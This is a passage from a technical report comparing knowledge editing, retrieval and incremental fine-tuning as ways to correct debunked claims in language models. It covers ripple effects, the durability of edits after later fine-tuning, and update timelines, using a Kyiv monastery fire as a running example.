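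Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that the scoring method can change which editor looks best. They edited GPT-J with 16 CounterFact facts at a time. When the test compared the probabilities of two possible answers, the editor MEMIT scored 86.6%, while putting the new facts in the prompt scored 79.4%. When the test searched the model's replies for the right answer, MEMIT scored 46.2% and the prompt 51.1%. The second test is more relevant to correcting debunked claims, because chatbot users read whole replies.

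### Training the model to use its edits

*EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested editing on freely written replies, with another language model as the judge. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to zsRE questions only 18.7% of the time. Fang and colleagues had reported 94.5% on the same dataset after twice as many edits, but they edited facts in batches. Their test was also much easier because it checked each word of the answer with the correct preceding words already in place.

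EtCon, short for "edit then consolidate", has two stages. In the first, the model writes out its reasoning for a question, and the software replaces the final answer with the new one. Fine-tuning then trains only selected feed-forward layers on the result, and each example stops changing the weights once its answer has become sufficiently more probable. In the second stage, the model writes several replies to each question, and reinforcement learning makes replies more likely if they score above the group's average for accuracy, format and consistency.

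After 1,000 zsRE edits with EtCon, Qwen2.5-7B gave the new answer to 69.4% of the original questions and 60.8% of rewordings, compared with 15.9% and 11.5% with AlphaEdit. Its score on unrelated questions fell from 28.5% before editing to 24.4% with EtCon and 6.8% with AlphaEdit. On CounterFact, edits with EtCon produced the new answer 59.6% of the time.

The second stage also improved other methods. Adding it to AlphaEdit on Llama 3 8B raised the share of correct answers from 18.7% to 50.4%. The same stage raised an unedited model's score only from 2.8% to 5.2%, so most of the gain depended on having made the edit first. The second stage didn't repair the damage AlphaEdit had done to the score on unrelated questions, which had dropped from 38.6% to 6.3% and stayed there or slightly below.

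EtCon trains on a question and a full reply, so an editor could in principle use it to teach a denial such as "No, *Le Point* never published that." The benchmarks in the study all supply a new answer, so they don't test whether it can teach denials. EtCon also lacks ROME's main attraction, which is that a short calculation replaces training.

In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that a model's mathematics and programming abilities collapse under editing long before its encyclopedic knowledge does. They trace this to the Wikipedia text that editing methods use to estimate *C*. Wikipedia contains little mathematical working or code, so the calculation doesn't protect the directions those skills use.

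Moir estimates *C* from text that the model itself generates. The software gives the model one random token and lets it continue. Starting from the usual beginning-of-text marker worked less well, because models trained as assistants then produced repetitive openings such as "Certainly!" The rest of the editing method stays the same. Generating the text takes about two hours per model.

The largest gain came on Qwen3-8B after 20,000 AlphaEdit edits made in batches. With Moir, the model solved 79.9% of the school math problems in the GSM8K test, compared with 10.9% when *C* came from Wikipedia. Results on OLMo 2 7B were weaker. Between 1,000 and 5,000 edits, a combined score for the abilities that Moir should protect fell from 0.91 to 0.16, and the score for the edits themselves fell from 0.56 to 0.40. Moir therefore delays the damage, but how much depends heavily on the model. It also doesn't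 address the missing object in a denial.

### Later fine-tuning can erase an edit

Developers often fine-tune a model again after updating it, and companies that download open weights fine-tune them for their own products. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how fine-tuning affects edits, using 50 edited facts and 100 facts that GPT-2 XL already knew. They removed material related to the edited facts from the fine-tuning data. The model still generally lost more of the edited facts than of the facts it already knew. About 80% of the facts it already knew survived the editing, and that share hardly changed during fine-tuning.

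Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test of 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and fine-tuning method in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*. In the worst case for LoRA, they made 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 7B and then fine-tuned it on unrelated commonsense questions. The edits' success rate on zsRE fell from 93.2% to 50.5%, and to 24.4% when they trained all the weights instead. MEMIT edits to GPT-J survived much better. Of 1,000 edits, 99.1% worked before fine-tuning, 84.5% after LoRA and 98.7% after full training.

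AlphaEdit does less damage because it writes edits in directions that the model's other knowledge barely uses, but this may also make the edits fragile. Cheng and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions without hurting performance on the new task, so training does nothing to preserve the edits. Their figures need some caution because the same four results for MEMIT on Llama 2 appear under two different datasets, but the overall decline appears across several models and methods.

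The two studies had conflicting results on whether freezing the edited layers helps edits survive fine-tuning. Wen and Zhang edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL and fine-tuned only the layers after the fortieth, and the edits survived as well as the model's original knowledge did. Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers removed more edits than training every layer. The position of the trained layers could explain the difference. Training only layers well after the edit doesn't change the key that reaches the edited layer. Training earlier layers does change that key, so the model may no longer find the stored value even though the value is intact.

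A developer should therefore make edits after all other training and test them again on the finished model. Keeping the original weights and a list of the edits would also help. If investigators identified a different weapon at the monastery, the developer could remove the old edit from the list and apply the remaining edits to the original weights as one batch. Subtracting the old change from the current weights would be less reliable, because the software calculated every later edit with that change in place. Companies that had already downloaded the edited model would keep the outdated answer until they installed the new version.

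## Does a corrected model also change its answers to related questions?

Often it doesn't. After an edit, a model may correctly name the weapon that hit the Kyiv cathedral and still blame Ukraine when someone asks who fired it. Models usually work out these consequences better when the correction is in their context. Fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents can also correct related answers, but it makes the new answer hard to change if it later turns out to be wrong.

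### Which answers should change

The ripple effect of a correction is the set of other answers that ought to change with it. Cohen and colleagues define it formally in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They treat a model's knowledge as a set *K* of triples, each with a subject *e*, a relation *r* and an object *o*, and write an edit as

δ: (*e*, *r*, *o*) → (*e*, *r*, *o*\*)

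The ripple effect R(δ) of an edit δ is the set of triples the model has to add, change or delete for *K* to match the world after the edit. Some edits have far more consequences than others. If Rome moved from Italy to France, the model would also have to change the country of the Colosseum and the language people speak in the city.

Suppose a model has learned Russia's account of the monastery fire. An edit replaces (cathedral, hit by, Patriot missile) with (cathedral, hit by, Geran-2 drone). This table applies Cohen and colleagues' six criteria to that edit.

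| Criterion | Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization: a new fact that follows from the edit | Which Kyiv cathedral did a Russian drone hit on 15 June 2026? | none | the Dormition Cathedral |
| Compositionality I: a fact about the new object | Whose forces use the weapon that hit the cathedral? | Ukraine's | Russia's |
| Compositionality II: another route to the subject | What hit the main church of the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra? | a Patriot missile | a Geran-2 drone |
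| Subject aliasing: another name for the subject | What hit the Uspenskyi Cathedral? | a Patriot missile | a Geran-2 drone |
| Preservation: other correct objects | What else has damaged the cathedral? | an explosion in 1941 | no change |
| Relation specificity: other facts about the subject | Which city is the cathedral in? | Kyiv | no change |

Answering "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" correctly takes more steps of reasoning. The model has to infer from the drone that Russia was responsible, conclude that Ukraine wasn't, and then reject the question's premise. In NPR's test, where the chatbots could search the web, Gemini also explained that the claim "stems from a Russian disinformation campaign".

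For the claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France, R(δ) consists almost entirely of deletions, which remove the deserters, the investigation by *Le Point* and any French response to it. The formal definition covers deletions, but Cohen and colleagues' benchmark doesn't test them, because every question has an object that should be correct after the edit.

### The RippleEdits benchmark

That benchmark, RippleEdits, dates from 2023 and draws on the public database Wikidata. It contains 4,000 edits with about 19 to 27 questions each. Half of the edits are real facts that were new at the time, and half are made up, such as an extra sibling for the musician Prince. Cohen and colleagues tested ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND on models with up to 20 billion weights. They scored only edits that had worked and questions whose original answers the model had known.

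Average accuracy was still only 38% to 66%. The models scored at least 86.8% in every setting when the question used another name for the subject. Logical generalization was much less reliable. ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more facts that depend on the edit. Debunks often concern famous people and places, so the 5.5% figure may be more relevant.

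The best method Cohen and colleagues tested left the model's weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". It beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and by 29 on LLaMA 7B. Its failures were also less harmful, because more of them were non-answers, which are unhelpful but don't spread false claims. Among 200 LLaMA failures with each method, 71% of those with the prompt were non-answers such as "unknown", compared with 45% for ROME. Wrong or irrelevant answers made up 18% of the failures with the prompt and 34.5% with ROME.

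### Scores on later models

Later models show the same problem. *ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model, on the benchmark's popular subjects. After MEMIT edits, the model gave the new fact 99.8% of the time but scored only 18.6% on logical generalization. LoRA training did little better, at 23.7%. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 22.1% with MEMIT, so the larger model had no advantage here, although Cohen and colleagues had found that ROME worked better on larger models.

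Scores stay low even when the model has the background knowledge it needs. To infer who attacked the monastery, a model needs the new fact about the drone and an older, intermediate fact about who uses it. Without the intermediate fact, it will fail even if the edit worked. Dong and colleagues therefore kept only the questions for which Llama 3 8B knew the intermediate fact. With MEMIT-Merge, a variant of MEMIT, logical generalization was still 19.5%. Putting the intermediate fact in the prompt raised the score on multi-step questions from 33.2% to 68.4%, but logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 33.1%.

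RippleEdits can also make a method look better than it is. Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025), in the paper presenting their own method, *PropMEND*, found that for 31.9% of the test questions, the answer appears word for word in the new fact, so a model can get these right by repeating what it has just learned. When they scored these questions separately on Llama 3.2 1B, the results looked quite different.

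| Method | Answer appears in the new fact | Answer has to be inferred | Answer should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 11.6% | 9.2% | 27.7% |
| New fact in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
| Continued pretraining on the fact | 76.0% | 7.8% | 16.0% |
| MEMIT | 17.0% | 12.7% | 24.5% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% | 35.4% |

The last column leaves out a small group of questions whose answers appear in the new fact. Continued pretraining taught the model to repeat the fact but made it worse at everything else. All the scores for inferred answers are low, partly because such a small model often lacks the second fact needed for the inference. For example, it can't name the British prime minister's siblings if it has never learned who Keir Starmer's siblings are.

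Installing more corrected facts in a model doesn't necessarily improve its answers to related questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. An improved editing procedure installed many more facts than the original. But for facts that both procedures could install, logical generalization stayed at 33% in LLaDA and 50% in Dream. Those figures are weak evidence because they come from only nine edits in LLaDA and eight in Dream.

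### Why some related answers move and others don't

An update may reach a related answer only if both answers depend on the same weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tested this idea by comparing gradients. For each fact, they calculated how the probability of its answer *a* to a question *q* responds to every weight. They then took the cosine similarity of the two lists:

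GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇P(*a*ₓ | *q*ₓ), ∇P(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ))

This similarity is closely related to the dot product that predicts forgetting, but the gradients' lengths don't affect it. Suppose a model has two weights and the fact about what hit the cathedral has the gradient (3, 4). If the question of who fired the weapon has the gradient (4, 3), the similarity is 0.96, and a training step on the fact will also change that answer. If the same question in Ukrainian has the gradient (4, −3), the similarity is 0, and the step will leave the Ukrainian answer roughly unchanged.

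On GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, gradient similarity predicted fairly well which related answers would improve after ROME and MEMIT edits, with a correlation of up to 0.85. It had no clear relationship to answers that were supposed to stay the same. The explanation also fits the failures in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, where gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity near zero and edits in one language rarely carried over to the other.

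Negated statements had the opposite problem, changing when they should not have. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients of a statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit changed both. High gradient similarity therefore indicates that an edit to one statement will also change the other, whether or not logic requires it.

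Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the correlation to be causal. The data points also form two clusters, probably successful and unsuccessful edits, and the gap between them may account for part of the correlation. Still, the explanation is consistent with the advantage of putting a new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights. The model can then combine the fact with what it already knows when it answers, so no update has to change the related answer beforehand.

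### When the new answer turns up in the wrong place

An edit can also spread too far. Qin and colleagues found that models with the DiCaprio edit sometimes answered "Syria" when asked what language he speaks, although the answer should have become "Arabic". For this question, the gradient for "Syria" was closer to the edit than the gradient for "Arabic" was.

A reader would notice that a country is not a language, but the equivalent error about the monastery could be harder to spot. An edited model might answer "a Geran-2 drone" when asked what Russia's Defence Ministry blamed for the fire. That answer would be false, and it would hide the debunked claim.

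*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) calls the wanted changes to related answers positive ripple effects and the unwanted ones negative ripple effects, and notes that existing methods mostly address one or the other. A method that spreads a correction to related facts may therefore disturb more neighbouring facts that should stay the same, so a maintainer has to test for both effects.

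No maintainer can test every fact after every edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, choose which facts to check by measuring how strongly they overlap in a model's activations at a single layer, which takes less compute than calculating gradients. Across 11,427 facts, their measure's rank correlation with the side effects of edits was on average 62.2% higher than the baselines'. For the monastery edit, the facts to check might include other strikes on Kyiv or other fires in churches.

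Fine-tuning causes a different kind of intrusion, in which the model keeps bringing up the subject. Slocum and colleagues trained a model to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had done very well in trials. The model then mentioned Relyvrio in advice on writing a novel and on choosing a career in health policy. A model trained heavily on the monastery debunk might raise drone strikes with someone planning a holiday in Kyiv.

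One remedy was to start every training document with a short tag and exclude the tag from the loss. The model learned to associate the subject with the tag, which ordinary users never type. Combining the tag with ordinary web pages made the model much less likely to bring up the subject unnecessarily, though it still did so somewhat more often than before training. The remedy had little effect on the model's belief in the claim.

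### ChainEdit adds the consequences as extra edits

If a change doesn't spread by itself, an editor can write its consequences into the model too. ChainEdit automates this with rules that usually hold in Wikidata, such as that a person's mother is their father's spouse. The software keeps only the rules that the language model rates "true" or "usually true". When an editor changes the model's answer about who someone's father is, the software prompts the model for the new father's spouse and edits both parents together.

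ChainEdit raised MEMIT's logical generalization on Llama 3 8B from 18.6% to 58.7%, but the share of original edits that worked fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. MEMIT has trouble with several simultaneous edits to the same subject. MEMIT-Merge, which fixes this problem, reached 61.5% on logical generalization, and 98.2% of the original edits worked.

These gains probably overstate how much ChainEdit would help with news. Dong and colleagues mined rules specifically for the kinds of relation in RippleEdits, such as family ties and nationality. Even a rule that usually holds can produce a false fact. For example, a rule that a child's parents are married to each other fails for many families. Similarly, a rule that the country that made a weapon also fired it would lead to the false conclusion that the United States fired every Patriot missile that Ukraine launches.

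Some rules don't determine what should change. If an edit makes two people siblings, they should have the same father, but the rule doesn't specify whose father is the right one. Dong and colleagues also warn that the number of edits could grow exponentially as the set of rules expands. Even with only five consequences per debunk, a maintainer who added 30 debunks a day would make 180 edits a day and, within four weeks, reach the 5,000 edits at which AlphaEdit fell to chance level.

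### PropMEND learns how to spread a change

PropMEND uses a hypernetwork, a second neural network that determines how to change the model's weights. During training, the software computes the gradient for a new fact, alters it with the hypernetwork, and applies the result to the model. It then tests the model on questions that follow from the fact and adjusts the hypernetwork to make the right answers more likely. Once trained, the hypernetwork can process a new fact without a list of its consequences or any follow-up questions.

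Liu and colleagues wrote a second test that used only well-known places, people and works, so that gaps in the model's knowledge would matter less. In one question, an invented man was born in the United States and later lived in South Korea and China, and the model had to name the currency of his birth country. This table gives the share of such questions that Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly.

| Method | Familiar subjects and relations | New subjects and relations |
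|---|---|---|
| No update | 8.0% | 9.1% |
| MEMIT | 16.0% | 9.6% |
| New fact in the prompt | 63.1% | 51.9% |
| PropMEND | 64.0% | 17.7% |
| PropMEND, larger version | 98.5% | 17.8% |

"Familiar" here means that the real subjects and the relations had appeared in the hypernetwork's training. PropMEND matched the prompt on these, and no earlier method of changing the weights had come close in this test. But with new subjects and new relations, most of the advantage disappeared. The larger version, with a hypernetwork about 20 times the size and 30,000 training examples instead of 4,000, performed almost the same on the harder questions.

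The hypernetwork seems to have learned particular kinds of inference rather than a general ability to draw conclusions. Its performance depends heavily on the questions used in training. Training a smaller version on rewordings of the fact instead of follow-up questions cut its score on familiar material from 56.7% to 10.6%. A developer could perhaps train a hypernetwork on past debunks, with questions about attackers, weapons and faked sources, but the next false claim may require an inference that none of the earlier ones required.

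Liu and colleagues tested only one new fact at a time and scored only short answers. In early trials with longer answers, PropMEND tended to make the model's writing worse, which would be a serious fault in a chatbot. Their larger hypernetwork also has 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model it edits.

### How deeply does a model hold a new claim?

A model could pass all of these tests and still abandon the new answer as soon as a user objects. Slocum and colleagues therefore studied what they call depth of belief. They asked whether a model uses a claim in other tasks, defends it under pressure, and represents it in its activations the way it represents facts from ordinary training.

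They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false claims, one at a time, by three methods. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 persuasive system prompts and used the best one. For editing, they split a detailed description of each claim into single-sentence facts and installed them with AlphaEdit. For fine-tuning, they generated varied documents about each claim and trained the model on them.

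The researchers tested whether the models used this claim by having them write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. The prompted and fine-tuned models generally used the false temperature. The AlphaEdit models usually didn't, and often learned one aspect of a claim but not the rest. Adding more rewordings of each edit did not consistently help.

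Varied documents worked better than paraphrases mainly on these indirect tasks. On direct questions, the two worked about equally well. A maintainer who tests only direct questions such as "What hit the cathedral?" could therefore miss the main weakness of a repetitive training set. Fine-tuning on English documents also changed the model's answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, unlike the edits to Baichuan. That would be useful for correcting a claim that circulates mainly in Russian.

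The methods differed more when the researchers challenged the models. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles. They also asked the models to find the errors in a text that repeated the claim, and had Claude argue against it for four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly stuck to the claim unless it was absurd, and some defended it with details from their training documents. The prompted models often abandoned it, and the AlphaEdit models did poorly here too.

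Longer reasoning didn't help the fine-tuned models find their mistake. The researchers let Qwen3-32B reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and encouraged it to look for contradictions, but it changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it described 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F.

For the internal test, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations to separate true statements from false ones. It classified most claims from both prompting and fine-tuning as true. A stricter probe, trained on a smaller model to look for any difference between implanted falsehoods and true statements, detected most of the falsehoods, but it missed every fine-tuned claim about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A difference found by the probe doesn't prove that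 the model disbelieves the claim, because it may reflect the style of the generated documents.

Claims about events after the cutoff are the closest match to a new debunk, but their results are the hardest to interpret. The untrained model already favoured many of the false versions, because the researchers chose surprising real events and the false versions stated that these hadn't happened. It also declined to answer about half of the open questions in this group, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model, and the scores exclude those refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a model can come to hold such claims firmly than of how much the training contributed.

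### Defending a correction and withdrawing it

A model that sticks to a correction when challenged is useful if the correction is right. Someone who believes Russia's account of the monastery fire may argue with a chatbot for several turns, paste in an article from a state news agency, or tell it that its developers have misled it. If the model gives way, the user leaves more convinced. The prompting results suggest that a model given a debunk in its system prompt could give way like this. However, the prompts in the experiment were false, and many of them contradicted what the model had learned. A true debunk of a claim from after the cutoff would conflict less with what the model has learned, so it might hold up better.

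The same firmness is a drawback if investigators later identify a different weapon. A maintainer who uses retrieval can rewrite one record, and the model will then reason from the new version. A fine-tuned model might keep naming the Geran-2 despite the new evidence. In the experiment, telling the model that it had been trained on something false lowered its belief only slightly. That warning didn't identify the false claim or supply the right answer, so a notice that did both could work better. Removing the LoRA correction would be safer, if the developer had trained it separately from other corrections.

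With a method like ChainEdit, the maintainer also has to decide whether to keep each added consequence. If the weapon turned out to be a Russian cruise missile, the answer to "Who attacked the monastery?" would still be Russia, but the maintainer would have to remove an edit stating that the weapon was based on an Iranian design. To tell these cases apart, the maintainer needs a list of every added consequence and the finding it depends on.

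## How do retrieval, incremental training and editing compare on the same task?

None of the major side-by-side studies tests debunks. They all teach a model new facts, so they are a better guide to teaching it a replacement claim, such as "a Russian drone", than to teaching it that a claim is false. Retrieval had the best overall scores in the studies from 2023 to 2025. In a 2026 study, an elaborate form of training did better than retrieval, mainly on questions about consequences. Editing the weights scored lower overall than retrieval in every study that included both.

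### Facts newer than the model

*Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison, now mostly of historical interest. It tested three 7-billion-weight models on 910 multiple-choice questions about US events after the models' training. The researchers either let the software search Wikipedia passages about the events or trained the models on those passages. One training version added ten paraphrases of each passage.

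| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 48.1% | 35.3% | 45.6% |
| Retrieval | 87.5% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 50.4% | 21.9% | 51.1% |
| Fine-tuning with paraphrases | 58.8% | 39.2% | 56.6% |
| Retrieval and fine-tuning with paraphrases | 83.0% | 52.0% | 82.6% |

Random guessing would score 25%. Fine-tuning became more accurate as the number of paraphrases rose, but it never came close to retrieval, and adding it to retrieval made the results worse. The search was easy because each question came from a passage in the store. The study didn't include knowledge editing.

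A much larger test did. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a benchmark called WikiBigEdit from changes to Wikidata between February and July 2024. It has 506,035 questions with answers, in eight batches, and the researchers used it on five models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For retrieval, they stored every question with its answer and put the two closest matches in the prompt. They also trained a LoRA correction on each batch in turn. In a variant called merging, they moved the weights only a quarter of the way from their old values to the newly trained ones after each batch. These are the average scores for Llama 3 8B:

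| Method | Original question | Reworded | Two new facts combined | Similar facts that should not change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.9% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 46.9% |
| Retrieval | 99.2% | 86.2% | 49.7% | 56.3% |
| LoRA | 62.8% | 56.3% | 43.2% | 46.0% |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8% | 59.8% | 47.7% | 58.2% |

The starting scores look high for new facts, especially since the paper elsewhere lists 82% of the questions as unsolved. The scoring probably gives credit for partly correct answers.

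On Llama 2 7B, accuracy with the editing methods ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred edits. WISE, which keeps its edits in a separate copy of some weights, lasted longer, but its accuracy was back at the unedited model's level by 10,000 edits.

The 99.2% for retrieval means little, because the store contained the test question itself. The 86.2% for reworded questions is more informative. Retrieval also got worse at reworded questions from earlier batches as the store grew, because it returned newer entries instead of the relevant ones. A store that gains 30 debunks a day would have only about 11,000 after a year, so this should be a smaller problem, except among debunks about the same event.

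The comparison also put training at a disadvantage. Thede and colleagues trained on bare questions and answers, whereas other experiments have found that models learn a fact better from varied documents. They also excluded every case where a subject and relation had several correct objects. Because a Wikidata change always supplies an answer, the test could not have included a claim that has no true replacement, such as the one about Ukrainian soldiers in France.

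### Corrections that arrive one at a time

Debunks usually arrive one at a time, not in batches of tens of thousands. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) likewise gave three models one update at a time and tested them after the last one. The updates were made-up facts from two datasets, with 839 and 1,301 items. They compared their own method, Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), with ten methods that they class as editing, two of which are forms of fine-tuning.

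SCR stores new facts as text and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A search tool picks the facts most similar to the question, and the model then chooses the best match or replies that none is relevant. If it chooses a fact, it uses that fact to answer. Otherwise, it answers as usual. The model's check is useful because a fact can be similar to a question without answering it. For example, a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's mother closely resembles a stored fact about his citizenship.

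This table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on the larger dataset. An answer counted as correct if the right words appeared near the start of the reply.

| Method | Original question | Reworded | Unrelated answers kept | Related answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 78.9% | 66.6% | 98.7% | 41.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 77.3% | 65.2% | 76.4% | 13.7% |
| GRACE | 97.4% | 3.7% | 100% | 7.7% |
| WISE | 13.6% | 13.2% | 91.5% | 6.2% |
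| ROME | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.5% |
| AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

AlphaEdit almost matched SCR on the first two measures, but it did much more damage to other answers. On the smaller dataset, it gave the new answer to 58.5% of the original questions, compared with 92.4% for SCR. On Llama 2 it scored zero on every measure, which He and colleagues attribute to settings its developers tuned for Llama 3.

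Some methods that failed here can handle a few corrections. On Llama 2, ROME averaged about 45% across the four measures after ten edits and zero after 100.

To handle debunks, SCR would need to have the model also check whether a stored fact contradicts something the question assumes. Its current prompt tells the model to reply "no relevant fact" if the stored facts cannot answer the question. A user who asks "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?" wants a motive, and a record about a Russian drone doesn't contain one, so the model might discard the record and answer from its weights.

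### Working out what follows from a new fact

Retrieval was weakest when an answer depended on more than one new fact. In the WikiBigEdit test, the search found both necessary facts for only 10% of such questions, probably because the link between them never appeared in the question. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models had trouble combining them.

In *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026) focused on this weakness. They invented 41 events set between 2030 and 2035, including typhoons, an election and a football World Cup. No model could have read about these events, and the new facts rarely contradict what models already know. In the main test, they gave 542 of the facts to Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 3 4B and asked 1,314 questions. Some questions required linking several facts, and others asked about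 likely consequences, such as how a disaster would affect the local economy.

The training method, SYNAPSE, has two stages. GPT-4.1 first writes news articles about the events, and the model trains on them by predicting the next word. The model then trains on pairs of answers, learning to prefer answers that reach the new fact through reasoning over ones that are outdated, invented or needless refusals. Other pairs teach it to decline questions it has no basis for answering, and half of all the pairs are general examples intended to protect its other abilities.

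| Method, on Llama 3.1 8B | One fact | Several facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 retrieved facts | 91.2% | 31.6% | 38.6% |
| 32 retrieved facts | 95.5% | 44.0% | 41.4% |
| MEMIT | 11.0% | 5.1% | 12.9% |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| SYNAPSE | 87.5% | 44.2% | 84.3% |
| SYNAPSE and 10 retrieved facts | 98.5% | 54.8% | 76.9% |

With 32 retrieved facts, the untrained model did as well as SYNAPSE on chains of facts and better on single facts. SYNAPSE did much better on questions about consequences. Some of that advantage probably comes from answering more often, since SYNAPSE had practised similar questions, while the methods that put facts in the prompt declined to answer 44% of them. A chatbot correcting a claim about a war needs to infer who attacked from the type of weapon, but it shouldn't speculate more about what happens next.

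The simpler training methods, LoRA and one that trains a single layer, did badly, averaging 12% across the three models. Retrieval with a poorly chosen search method did little better. Several systems that look up facts step by step averaged 17% and declined to answer most questions.

SYNAPSE had small side effects on Llama 3.1 8B, whose score on the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro fell from 44.5% to 43.8%. Without the general examples, the score fell to 40.4%. A separate test replaced 100 facts that the model already knew, which is closer to debunking an old falsehood. When Zheng and colleagues trained only on the changed facts, accuracy on similar facts that should have stayed the same was 10.0%. Adding examples of unaffected facts raised it to 52.1%, close to the 54.1% the model scored without training.

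The researchers installed all the facts in one batch and didn't test later updates. They also expect that noisy or contradictory reports would have to be reconciled before training. This is a serious gap because debunks nearly always come with contradictory reports.

### Why the same method scores 77% and 1%

After editing with AlphaEdit, the same model gave the new answer 77.3% of the time in one study and 0.9% in another. The choice of facts could explain much of the difference. Many of the invented events involve people and storms that the model hadn't learned about in training, and Zheng and colleagues argue that editing works by changing what a model associates with names it has already learned. If so, editing should work better for the monastery, which the model had learned about, than for "the deserters in France". The edited models also often wrote incoherent text.

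LoRA's results vary just as widely. It clearly improved accuracy when researchers trained the model on large batches, but the AdaLoRA variant eliminated nearly all correct answers when they trained it on one fact after another. For incremental training, the schedule of updates may matter as much as the method. A developer who trained the model every time a newsroom published a debunk would be updating it one fact at a time, the schedule that did worst.

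### The three routes side by side

This table shows how each method would probably perform on newly debunked claims, based on these comparisons and the evidence on forgetting, search and editing from earlier sections.

| | Retrieval | Incremental training | Knowledge editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to take effect | minutes with a curated store, hours with web search | about a day at best, usually weeks | hours |
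| Number of claims | hundreds of thousands, if the search can tell them apart | over a thousand in one batch; fewer one at a time | from about ten to a few thousand, depending on the method |
| Reach under rewording | good if the search finds the record | good with varied documents | uneven, and sometimes close to zero |
| Related answers | fair for one step, poor for chains | best with elaborate training, otherwise poor | poor |
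| Side effects | few, mostly from irrelevant records | forgetting, unless the training includes other material | damage that grows with each edit |
| Cost per question | up to twice the answering time | none | usually none |
| Access needed | a search tool or a place in the prompt | the weights or a training service | the weights |
| Record of sources | stored with the claim and easy to show to users | a separate log | a separate log |
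| Withdrawal | delete or replace the record | remove a correction or retrain from a saved version | rebuild from the original weights |

Retrieval has a larger advantage in the access row than it did two years ago, because OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. *FineTuneBench* (2024) tested whether customers could add knowledge through commercial fine-tuning services.

"None" in the cost row refers only to the cost of answering. Training and editing cost money once, however many people ask about the claim, while retrieval adds a cost to every question that triggers a search. If a chatbot gets a million questions a day and only three are about the monastery, it still has to check the store for all of them unless a cheaper filter screens out unrelated questions first.

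### From a published debunk to a changed answer

Suppose StopFake has just published its debunk of the claim that a Patriot missile hit the monastery, 24 hours after the claim appeared. The table shows what happens to the correction on each route. The last column uses the earlier example of a narrative whose rate of new views halves every 43 hours.

| Route | Measured time | Assumed time | Total | Views already past |
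|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated store | seconds to answer | 30 minutes to write and check the record | 30 minutes | 33% |
| Live web search | seconds to answer | 6 hours for the search engine to index the page | 6 hours | 38% |
| Editing | 3 minutes for ten edits | 1 hour to choose the edits, 2 to test them, 1 to install the new weights | 4 hours | 36% |
| Training on this debunk | 30 minutes to generate text, 24 minutes to train | 2 hours to check the wording, 24 to test the model, 1 to install it | 28 hours | 57% |
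| Monthly training run | 73 hours for 1,536 facts | 15 days' wait, then the same checks | 19 days | over 99% |

The editing time comes from He and colleagues, who measured 16 seconds per AlphaEdit edit on Llama 2 7B. We assumed ten edits to cover different names for the cathedral and the fire. The training times come from Zheng and colleagues, who took 54 minutes in total to generate text and train a model on 20 facts about one disaster, using two Nvidia H100 processors. Both methods would need much more computing on a frontier model.

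Human work takes up most of the time on the faster routes. Making the training ten times faster would save 22 minutes out of 28 hours, whereas halving the tests would save 12 hours. A developer can skip some tests when adding a record to a retrieval store, because the weights haven't changed and the worst outcome is usually a bad answer about one subject. A change to the weights could make any answer worse, so the developer has to check far more.

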